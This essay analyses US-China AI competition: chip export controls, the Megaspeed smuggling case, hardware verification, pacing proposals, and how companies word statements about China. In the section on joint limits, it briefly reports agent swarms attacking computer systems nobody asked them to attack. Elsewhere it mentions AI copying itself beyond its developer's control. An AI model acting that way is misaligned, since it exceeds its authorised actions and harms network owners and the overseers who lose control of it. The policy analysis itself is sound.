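This objection would be strong if the general concern rested on capability alone, but the concern also rests on institutions, so the same test gives different results for the two countries. The United States is some months ahead of China on capability and has much stronger restraints at home. A person can hold the general concern and still conclude that China is the greater danger to its own citizens.

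The advantage of democracies is also smaller in some areas. Courts and voters do a lot to restrain what a government does to its citizens, but much less to restrain its hacking abroad. American elections do little to protect a telephone company in Brazil if the NSA wants to enter its network. AI could also weaken democratic institutions, as Mowshowitz warns, so a judgment about American institutions in 2026 may not hold in 2036.

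A country's political system may matter very little to the risk of losing control of an AI system, because free elections don't make a model any easier to control. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation will suffice. This argument is much more persuasive about loss of control than about surveillance and repression, where it goes too far because it matters enormously who holds the technology.

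## Choose measures that fit the concern

A measure can work as intended without addressing the concern behind it. Cutting China off from American chips would not constrain an American president whose weapons obey any order, and Chinese developers would not slow down because both countries promised to keep people in charge of weapons. A concern about one actor calls for denial, which means withholding something from that actor, while a general concern calls for measures that bind every powerful state, including the speaker's own.

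| Measure | How it works | What it costs | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Keeps chips, models or services from a named state | Lost sales, friction with third countries, a rival with more reason to build its own | Restricted chips turn up in the rival's data centers, or its models keep pace without them |
| Restraint | A state gives up certain uses of its own AI | Some military or intelligence advantage | Leaks, lawsuits or operations that cross the stated line |
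| Reassurance | A state gives its rivals evidence that it is holding back | Secrets, and sometimes weapons | Rivals keep preparing for the worst |
| Verified joint limits | Both sides accept the same cap and check each other | Speed and secrets | Undeclared chips, or models too good for the declared amount of computing |

### Chip controls up to November 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026. By then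 the best chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under license.

Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. A new rule, in force since November 19, tries to stop this in three ways:

- Sellers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
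- Sellers also need a license to supply such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company that qualifies for an exemption.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

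$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That is under 1% of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a developer can't get around the rule by splitting a large training run between them. The developer might still spread lighter work, such as answering users' questions, over many unconnected sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

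The rule fits a specific concern only loosely. Like Anthropic's ownership rule, it classifies companies by where they are headquartered, so it treats a Chinese shopping site and a Chinese arms maker alike. It also puts new burdens on friendly countries while exempting many American companies there, which gives governments in Southeast Asia some reason to see it as trade policy.

### Megaspeed

A rule about what sellers know works only if somebody acts on that knowledge. The American authorities had plenty of warning about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is investigating possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still went on to import $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed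 imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 each, that would buy about 20,000 chips, or 26 times the new threshold if they were H100s.

These imports don't prove that the chips went on to China. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of renting computing power to Chinese customers, and it was unclear whether the law allowed this. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about past rentals contestable.

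The evidence that the government delayed is stronger than the evidence that the company is guilty. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2, 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's export bureau. The department also held off for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, its export blacklist, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed it to act. In early November, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day of the blacklisting, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

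The rule on remote access also bypassed Commerce to some extent. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from Commerce's export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. If the bureau that has to enforce the rule didn't want it, more cases like Megaspeed are likely.

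### What stricter controls would buy

Rhodium Group compared two policies. In the transactional one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict one, the United States shuts off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200s. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

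| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Compute is only a means to better models, so these ratios need converting into months. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the amount required halves every $h$ months, and China gets these improvements at the same time either way, then the strict policy sets China back in 2027 by a further

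$$h \times \log_2\left(\frac{12}{7}\right) \approx 0.78\,h \text{ months}$$

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a halving time of about eight months, which would make the extra delay six months. Progress has probably sped up since then, and if the halving time were four months, the delay would be three months.

The strict policy would therefore extend the United States' present lead of four to nine months to roughly seven to 15 months in 2027. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that more chips allow, which would lengthen the lead by helping a country find better algorithms first. It also leaves out distillation, which would shorten the lead.

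### Whether denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Huang and several of Trump's technology advisers argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and that keeping China dependent on American chips would be wiser. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 program and its national chip fund years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's efforts to become self-sufficient.

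Recent sales support Anthropic on this point. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s even though they could get licenses, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A country that turns down the chips won't become dependent on them. But with so few orders, withdrawing the licenses would achieve little, so most of the benefit of a strict policy would have to come from stopping smuggling and remote access.

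If the critics are entirely right, and China succeeds in making chips only if the United States is strict, Rhodium's figures put the gap in 2030 at fivefold under either policy. In that worst case, strict controls gain nothing by 2030, though they still give the United States a larger lead in the years before. If Chinese chipmakers struggle regardless, strict controls more than triple the gap. Denial therefore looks worthwhile on compute alone.

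The figures leave out some of the drawbacks of denial, though. China could retaliate, for example by restricting the rare earth metals that American factories need. Chinese-designed chips would also be harder for foreigners to inspect, which matters for any later agreement. For supporters of strict controls, the most important measure to watch is Chinese chip output. If it is rising quickly by 2028, the controls are delaying China by only a few years.

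### Whether a lead helps safety talks

Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety and argues that they will go best if the United States has a large lead, because it could then negotiate from strength.

A freeze is hard to negotiate because the side that is behind has little reason to accept it. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missile forces came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads, they had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A lead seems to make it harder to agree on limits to the weapons themselves, but not on measures to reduce a shared danger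 such as fallout.

Chinese reactions fit this pattern. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them. China's Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it.

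But this anger hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. The rule on remote access came out days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the presidents still reached an agreement on military AI. The American lead at the time was a matter of months, shorter than the one to two years that Anthropic thinks would help. The agreement was modest, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments can discuss shared dangers without a large American lead or an end to export controls. Western countries also restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the arms control negotiations of the Cold War.

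### Restraint and reassurance

Restraint can address a general concern about the United States, but chip controls can't, because the United States has the chips. At home, restraint means laws that limit, for example, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Abroad, a government might promise not to use AI against another country's nuclear command systems, or not to let AI improve itself without people involved.

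*Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) addresses the harder problem of how a leading state could convince its rivals that it is holding back. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a government that planned to break it would make it too. In a 1997 paper, James Fearon distinguished two more convincing kinds of signal. A government can give something up now, or it can arrange to suffer serious consequences later if it breaks its word.

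A government that reports the software flaws its models find, for example, makes an immediate sacrifice, because it could have used those flaws as weapons. Rivals can see the fixes but not how many flaws the government kept back, so the signal is only partial. Still, a state could start tomorrow without anyone else's agreement.

Laws are the main way to attach consequences to a broken promise. If Congress banned a use of AI, a president who ignored the ban would risk lawsuits and leaks. This reassures other countries only in part, because much of what worries them would be secret. American courts also do little for foreigners, and Chinese courts can't bind the Communist Party, so evidence that doesn't depend on either country's courts would be better.

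### Showing what chips are not doing

The evidence could come from the chips themselves. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later.
2. The developer keeps records of each training run, detailed enough to prove that the run produced those weights.
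3. Inspectors track where chips are made and sold, so that no one can build up a hidden stock.

Later proposals for "hardware-enabled guarantees" add a second processor, sealed in with the chip, that checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules and can block it if it doesn't. A state could then keep its chips' work secret while showing that they were not training a forbidden model.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the declared chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors check $s$ of them at random, then

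$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1-(1-f)^s$$

If 1% of a site's chips are being used to cheat, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% are, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

The formula covers only declared chips. Satellites can help find undeclared ones, but not precisely. The top of Epoch AI's range for Horinger was about four times the bottom, even though the site's location was known. A government that wanted to cheat would hide smaller sites or stock them with smuggled chips. So chip controls and verification both need good records of where the chips are, even though they serve different concerns.

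These methods are not ready. Each country would need to trust hardware that the other might have designed, and someone would have to ensure that a captured or altered chip couldn't send false reports. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe verification as a young science and note that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* is encouraged by the nuclear case, in which verification technology allowed the superpowers to limit their arsenals without naive trust. The comparison is useful but optimistic, because a training run produces nothing as easy to see as a missile. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors sat outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came through the gate.

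### Three proposals for joint limits

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

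His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Then companies in democracies, with their governments' help, would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, while training and research continue.

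Anthropic has already taken the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds an outline for American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also proposes that the United States pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

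Amodei's June essay had instead proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and deny the technology to adversaries. Any country that met the coalition's standards could eventually join, and Amodei hopes that the whole world will. But one of the standards is to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. To meet it, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the tools it uses to stay in power.

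The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, led jointly by the United States and China, until it is safe to continue. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took in 2022. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let monitors check its use.

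The two limits are meant to work together. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A hidden cluster of 16 would therefore need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about five years, to reach the banned size. Better algorithms would weaken the limit, since a smaller run could then produce a dangerous model, so the agreement would also restrict research.

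| Proposal | What it asks of China | What it asks of the United States | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Cooperate on safety, and in time on pace, while still cut off from American chips | Legal limits on its own developers | Evaluators inside companies; no settled method for China |
| Amodei's coalition | Give up AI-powered repression in order to join | Share chips with members and accept the same safeguards | No method set out |
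| MIRI's agreement | Stop large training runs and register its chips | The same | Chip tracking, monitoring of data centers, checks on researchers |

Only MIRI's agreement would place the same requirements on both countries, so it best fits a general concern, but it is also the hardest to get either government to sign. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the halt would be costly for industry and financial markets. The coalition best fits a concern about authoritarian rule, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse the terms it offers. The pacing plan is the most likely of the three to start, because an American company can take the first step alone.

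Placing evaluators inside frontier labs would be difficult to extend to China. Someone with an employee's access can see whether a lab follows its safety rules and how it builds its models. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's citizens do that work, so each would need either evaluators from a third country or a way to check its rival's evaluators.

### Whether pacing is a gift to China

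Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, gives the commonest objection in the title. It has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose the United States has a lead of $L$ months and slows to a fraction $k$ of its former speed, while China carries on as before. China draws level after $L/(1-k)$ months, and by then the United States has put off its own progress by

$$(1-k)\times\frac{L}{1-k} = L \text{ months}$$

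A country can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind, however gradually it slows down. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, but the United States leads by four to nine months. This helps explain why he combines pacing with export controls, since a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow the delay he wants. It also explains why Beijing sees a call for caution as a plan to contain China.

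The objection is weaker if China's progress depends on America's. mtslive's *America First* asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. If a share $d$ of China's speed comes from distilling or copying American models, China slows down when the United States does, and an American lead of $L$ allows a delay of $L/(1-d)$. With a six-month lead and $d$ at one half, the United States could delay for a year. But half is probably too high, given how well Chinese developers have done since Anthropic restricted distillation in June.

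Leavy's charge doesn't apply to what Anthropic has done, though. Evaluators inside the company may slow its work slightly, but they give China nothing, and Puel describes the unilateral commitments as modest. The charge would apply to a large American slowdown without China, which Amodei hasn't proposed. He still rejects a halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

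### Who should set the pace

Other critics object to Amodei's role. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) accuses him of stirring up an AI cold war while denying it. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) calls him perhaps the most annoying chief executive in the country. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese open models it wants to restrain.

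Xiao's point is the most serious, and it also applies within the United States. A speed limit for the whole industry protects whichever companies are ahead when it begins, and Anthropic is one of them. Amodei says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers could take their time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller competitor could reasonably call this coordination a cartel, which is why antitrust law is an obstacle.

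Companies couldn't enforce a pace on their own. Leicht notes that if one major developer refuses to take part, the risk barely falls. He adds that the industry hasn't agreed whether pacing would limit models' abilities, their computing power or the share of a company's resources that goes into new systems. A government would have to turn any agreement into law, and as of September Trump wasn't interested. Companies can still help by opening themselves to inspection and showing which checks are practical. But elected officials should decide how fast the industry moves, since people outside the companies bear most of the risk.

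Beijing also rejected the idea, and its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. Singer thinks the rejection reflects the state of relations more than a fixed position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth for mid-December in Miami. Their agreements on AI are much narrower than any of the three proposals and don't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

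The September summit in Washington produced a US-China channel for handling AI incidents and a promise by both governments to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The article reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The channel could be useful in a case like the one that alarmed Amodei. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing might mistake it for an NSA attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. But the public announcements leave the most important details open: what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one, and whether it must report an accident that the other side hasn't noticed.

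Bessent said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major operation without a human. These are three different rules. The first would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would allow an officer to launch a thousand drones that then choose all their own targets.

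Even the narrowest version goes beyond the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to check. An inspector who examined a drone afterward might be able to tell whether it had waited for a signal, but not how long the person who sent the signal had to think. Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the competition over AI, and said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

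IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The incident channel would be a sensible place to start, because neither side would have to give up chips, weights or any part of its lead. The two governments could agree on a short list of events to report, such as an AI system breaking into a foreign network or copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. They could then stage an incident to test whether each side responds.

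## Write a company's position on a rival nation without hostility

A company's statement about a rival nation is hostile if it treats the whole nation as an enemy or expresses a wish for the nation to do badly as an end in itself. Harsh criticism isn't hostile in this sense. A company can accuse a government of interning innocent people, refuse to sell to it and ask for laws against smuggling without writing anything a reasonable citizen of that country would take as contempt.

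Careful wording also makes a statement more accurate, because loose terms such as "China" or "they" tend to hide gaps in the evidence. The company's own employees will read the statement too, and some of them may have grown up in the country it criticizes.

### Seven steps

1. Name the object of concern precisely. "China" can mean a ruling party, an army, a company or 1.4 billion people. Use the narrowest term that the evidence supports.
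2. State the conditions that make it a concern, in terms that could apply to any government, including the company's own.
3. Give dated evidence, say who found it, and include the accused party's answer.
4. Separate the government from its people and its researchers, in the company's rules as well as in its prose. A sentence about respect is worth little if the rules shut out everyone with a certain passport.
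5. Say which benefits the other country should still share, such as new medicines or research on AI safety.
6. Say what would change the position. It should be something the other side could actually do and outsiders could check.
7. Offer cooperation where interests meet, without requiring the other side to accept the restrictions first.

The sixth step is the hardest because it commits the company. A company that promises to lift a restriction once an auditor confirms certain facts may have to do so when it would rather not. A company also has no standing to set terms for how another country governs itself, so its conditions should mostly concern the company's own sales.

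### A hostile paragraph rewritten

Suppose an American AI company drafts this statement:

> China is stealing our technology to take over the world. The Chinese can't be trusted with AI this powerful, and we must keep them behind for good. Whoever wins this race will rule the century. Anyone who works with their labs is helping the enemy.

An acceptable version could read:

> We are concerned about any government that no independent court can restrain and that could use frontier AI to repress its people or attack other countries. The Chinese government is the clearest case today. In 2017 its police used software to pick out people for internment in Xinjiang, according to leaked police records. In March 2026 we traced 40,000 fraudulent accounts on our service to two Chinese AI developers, which deny the charge. We therefore don't sell to AI developers that the Chinese government can direct,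 and we support limits on the chips used to train the most capable models. We also refuse to help our own government carry out mass surveillance. Our concern is with the Chinese government, not with Chinese people. Chinese citizens who live where we operate can use our products on the same terms as anyone else, and we want patients in China to have any medicine that AI helps discover. We will review our sales rule every year, and will lift it for any developer that lets independent auditors confirm that it does no military or police work. With or without the rule, we would like to exchange warnings with Chinese developers about AI systems that break into networks or escape human control.

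The company and its 40,000 accounts are invented, but the Xinjiang evidence is real.

| Hostile draft | What is wrong with it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| "China is stealing our technology" | It blames a country for what two companies are accused of | The developers, a date, a number and their denial |
| "to take over the world" | It claims to know a motive and gives no evidence | Two harms the company fears, and a documented case of one of them |
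| "The Chinese can't be trusted" | It condemns a people | A condition that any government could meet or fail |
| "keep them behind for good" | Nothing the other side did could end the restriction | A yearly review, and an audit that a developer could pass |
| "Whoever wins this race will rule the century" | It suggests that the company's own side wants to rule | Nothing; the sentence adds no evidence |
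| "Anyone who works with their labs is helping the enemy" | It makes suspects of ordinary researchers | An offer to exchange warnings |

The new version also adds a limit on what the company will do for its own government, a benefit that Chinese patients should share, and a promise about Chinese citizens abroad. It is as strict as the draft about sales and chips. It is also much easier to challenge, since a reader can ask for the evidence about the accounts or check whether the yearly review took place. A company that isn't ready for such questions should leave those claims out.

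### Four statements by Anthropic

The earliest of Anthropic's four statements does best on several of these steps. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors, Amodei argued for stricter limits on chips. He wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He was concerned about the authoritarian government they answer to. In a footnote, he explained that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life.

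He was also careful with some of his evidence. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this because the reported total was a mix of three kinds of chip. He also included Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek had complied with the export controls. But he covered the Chinese government's conduct in a single sentence about human rights violations and aggression, with no example or date. He also didn't propose any cooperation or say what would change his position.

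The essay's hopes for the future are harder to reconcile with its courteous tone. Amodei preferred a "unipolar" world, in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI and might take a lasting lead "on the global stage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized this as a choice between living under all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. That summary is unkind but has some basis, because Amodei didn't explain what would restrain the winning side. Sharing AI's benefits, which the essay discusses in a footnote, would also take more than goodwill. The same chips can help design both weapons and drugs, so a country without enough of them would depend on others to share the results.

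The Senate testimony of December 2025 is less careful. Chhabra mostly named the Chinese Communist Party, documented his figures in footnotes and acknowledged that the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals. But he lumped Huawei's marketing in with "other CCP propaganda", as if the company and the party were the same thing. He told senators that the party rejects coexistence and wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, then introduced his own recommendations as ways to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". A Chinese reader would notice that he used the same word for a Chinese threat and an American goal. He wanted the United States and its allies to have as large a lead as possible in AI and in the many scientific, technological and manufacturing applications that it could transform.

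Chhabra's evidence about China's intentions is mixed. To show Xi's "revolutionary geopolitical ambition", he quoted Xi's phrase about changes not seen in a hundred years, from a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2022. In that speech, Xi talked mostly about the pandemic and the world economy, and called on countries to drop the Cold War mentality and seek peaceful coexistence. Xi may have called for coexistence only because he was addressing foreign business leaders, but the speech is no evidence that he opposes it. Chhabra's other quotation is better evidence, because Xi was talking about AI to his own officials and had less reason to be diplomatic. In April 2025 he told the party's Politburo to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Still, this shows only that Xi wants China to catch up and perhaps to lead, and Anthropic wants the United States to lead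 too.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison fails nearly every step. It doesn't separate the Chinese government from the companies that would buy most of the chips, and it gives no evidence. It is also inaccurate, because the chips have civilian uses, such as running a hospital's software, and nuclear weapons have none. Its one fair point is that a seller can regret arming a rival for a few years' revenue, but he could have said that without comparing China to North Korea.

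The remark also overshadowed a friendlier one. *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were both open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese firms would agree. Harvey put the nuclear comparison in the headline and the possible cooperation near the end. Journalists will nearly always do this, so a speaker who wants an offer noticed shouldn't make it in the same week as an insult.

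Anthropic did much better on the first four steps in its May 2026 paper. It named the party, stated a general condition, cited a lot of evidence and wrote that it "deeply respects the Chinese people and the accomplishments of the Chinese AI community". It also supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. But in summarizing why Chinese labs have kept up, it listed their talent beside "their knack for exploiting loopholes" and their distillation attacks. A researcher at a Chinese lab that has done neither would find the compliment hard to accept.

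The paper is also inconsistent about what kind of contest this is. Anthropic warned that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, then called the contest "in large part a race for compute". It described American and allied technology as "the tools for AI dominance" and ended by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

The larger problem is Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, in which AI transforms health care and the life sciences, American models are one to two years ahead, and China doesn't get similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that everyone should be able to benefit from AI, but the paper doesn't explain how a Chinese patient would benefit in the meantime. It also doesn't mention anything the Chinese government could do to end the concern.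 Anthropic could have filled both gaps in a paragraph, for example by proposing to share medical discoveries and naming a surveillance program whose closure would ease the concern.

A company that bases its position on a forecast should also explain what happens if the forecast is wrong. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical reading of the paper, points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027, whereas the paper's scenarios are set in 2028. The shift is small, and the paper forecasts such systems by 2028, not necessarily in that year. But if each deadline passes and the company then announces another urgent one, readers will reasonably conclude that the urgency was never based on the date.

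### Other American companies

OpenAI, like Anthropic, writes this way. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, which called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". OpenAI had some reason to worry that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to alter its models, since Chinese law gives the state wide powers. But those powers don't prove that the state controlled DeepSeek, which had grown out of a private hedge fund. Amodei's description of DeepSeek two months earlier was kinder and more accurate.

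Google's statement was vaguer. In February 2025 Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They didn't name China, so people there had little to object to, but they also gave no evidence that anyone could check. Although this was the gentlest of these statements, it came with a significant change in military policy, as Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

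Microsoft had the most precise rule, which treated DeepSeek's app and its open R1 model differently because they carry different risks, even though the same Chinese company made both. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees weren't allowed to use the app because their data might go to China and because of the risk of propaganda. But Microsoft was already offering R1 to customers on its own servers, where using the model doesn't send data to China. Smith also talked about winning. In an essay that January, he wrote that the best response to Chinese competition was to win the race rather than complain about it.

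### Chinese officials and companies

Chinese statements about the United States also have weaknesses. In September, after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the reply. Guo criticized conduct rather than Americans, and called for all parties to work together. His reply was courteous but had almost no substance, because he didn't answer the concerns about surveillance and military use behind the essay.

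A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV was more useful, though its tone was sharper. In late August it accused Anthropic of bad behavior and, as a condition for substantive talks on AI, demanded that the United States prove its companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Officials often use this account to signal policy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also asked both sides to draw a line together between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". That is a good request, and Anthropic would find it awkward because it counts Chinese companies' loss of foreign customers as a success in its preferred scenario. The account also gave the American government a condition it could meet, which Anthropic's May paper did not do for Beijing.

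Chinese companies mostly avoid the subject of state power. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and that China should contribute to basic innovation instead of merely following others. Neither remark was hostile. But no Chinese executive could safely publish the second step, a condition that might apply to the executive's own government, so we can infer little about these companies' views from their silence on Beijing. American companies can criticize Washington, so readers can fairly expect them to do so.

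### How researchers received it

The most direct evidence that wording can harm a company comes from Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked on Claude from October 2024 to September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He was probably referring to the announcement of Anthropic's ownership rule, which came 15 days before he resigned. He didn't disclose most of his other reasons because they involved internal information. He believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with the phrase, and he still recommended Anthropic as a place for physicists to start in AI.

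One resignation can't show how Anthropic's other Chinese employees felt. But Yao complained about Anthropic's statements, whereas most of its Chinese critics complain about its policies. Anthropic lost a researcher to Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, partly because of a phrase that its argument didn't need.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 after four months. He said the company sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of China", and of OpenAI, which could help justify pushing ahead (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This suggests that alarming language can also mislead the people who use it. Coxon added that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his concern was about a future risk.

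*Caught in the Crossfire*, a much larger study published in PNAS in 2023, shows how a hostile climate can affect scientists. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. This was at the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that had prosecuted academics over their links to China.

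| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Don't feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The last row makes the others more troubling. Most of these scientists were on America's side, but many were considering leaving anyway.

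The survey's volunteers may have been more worried than scientists who didn't answer. Suppose that scientists who had thought about leaving were twice as likely to take part as the rest. If their true share was $p$, then

$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = 0.61 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.44$$

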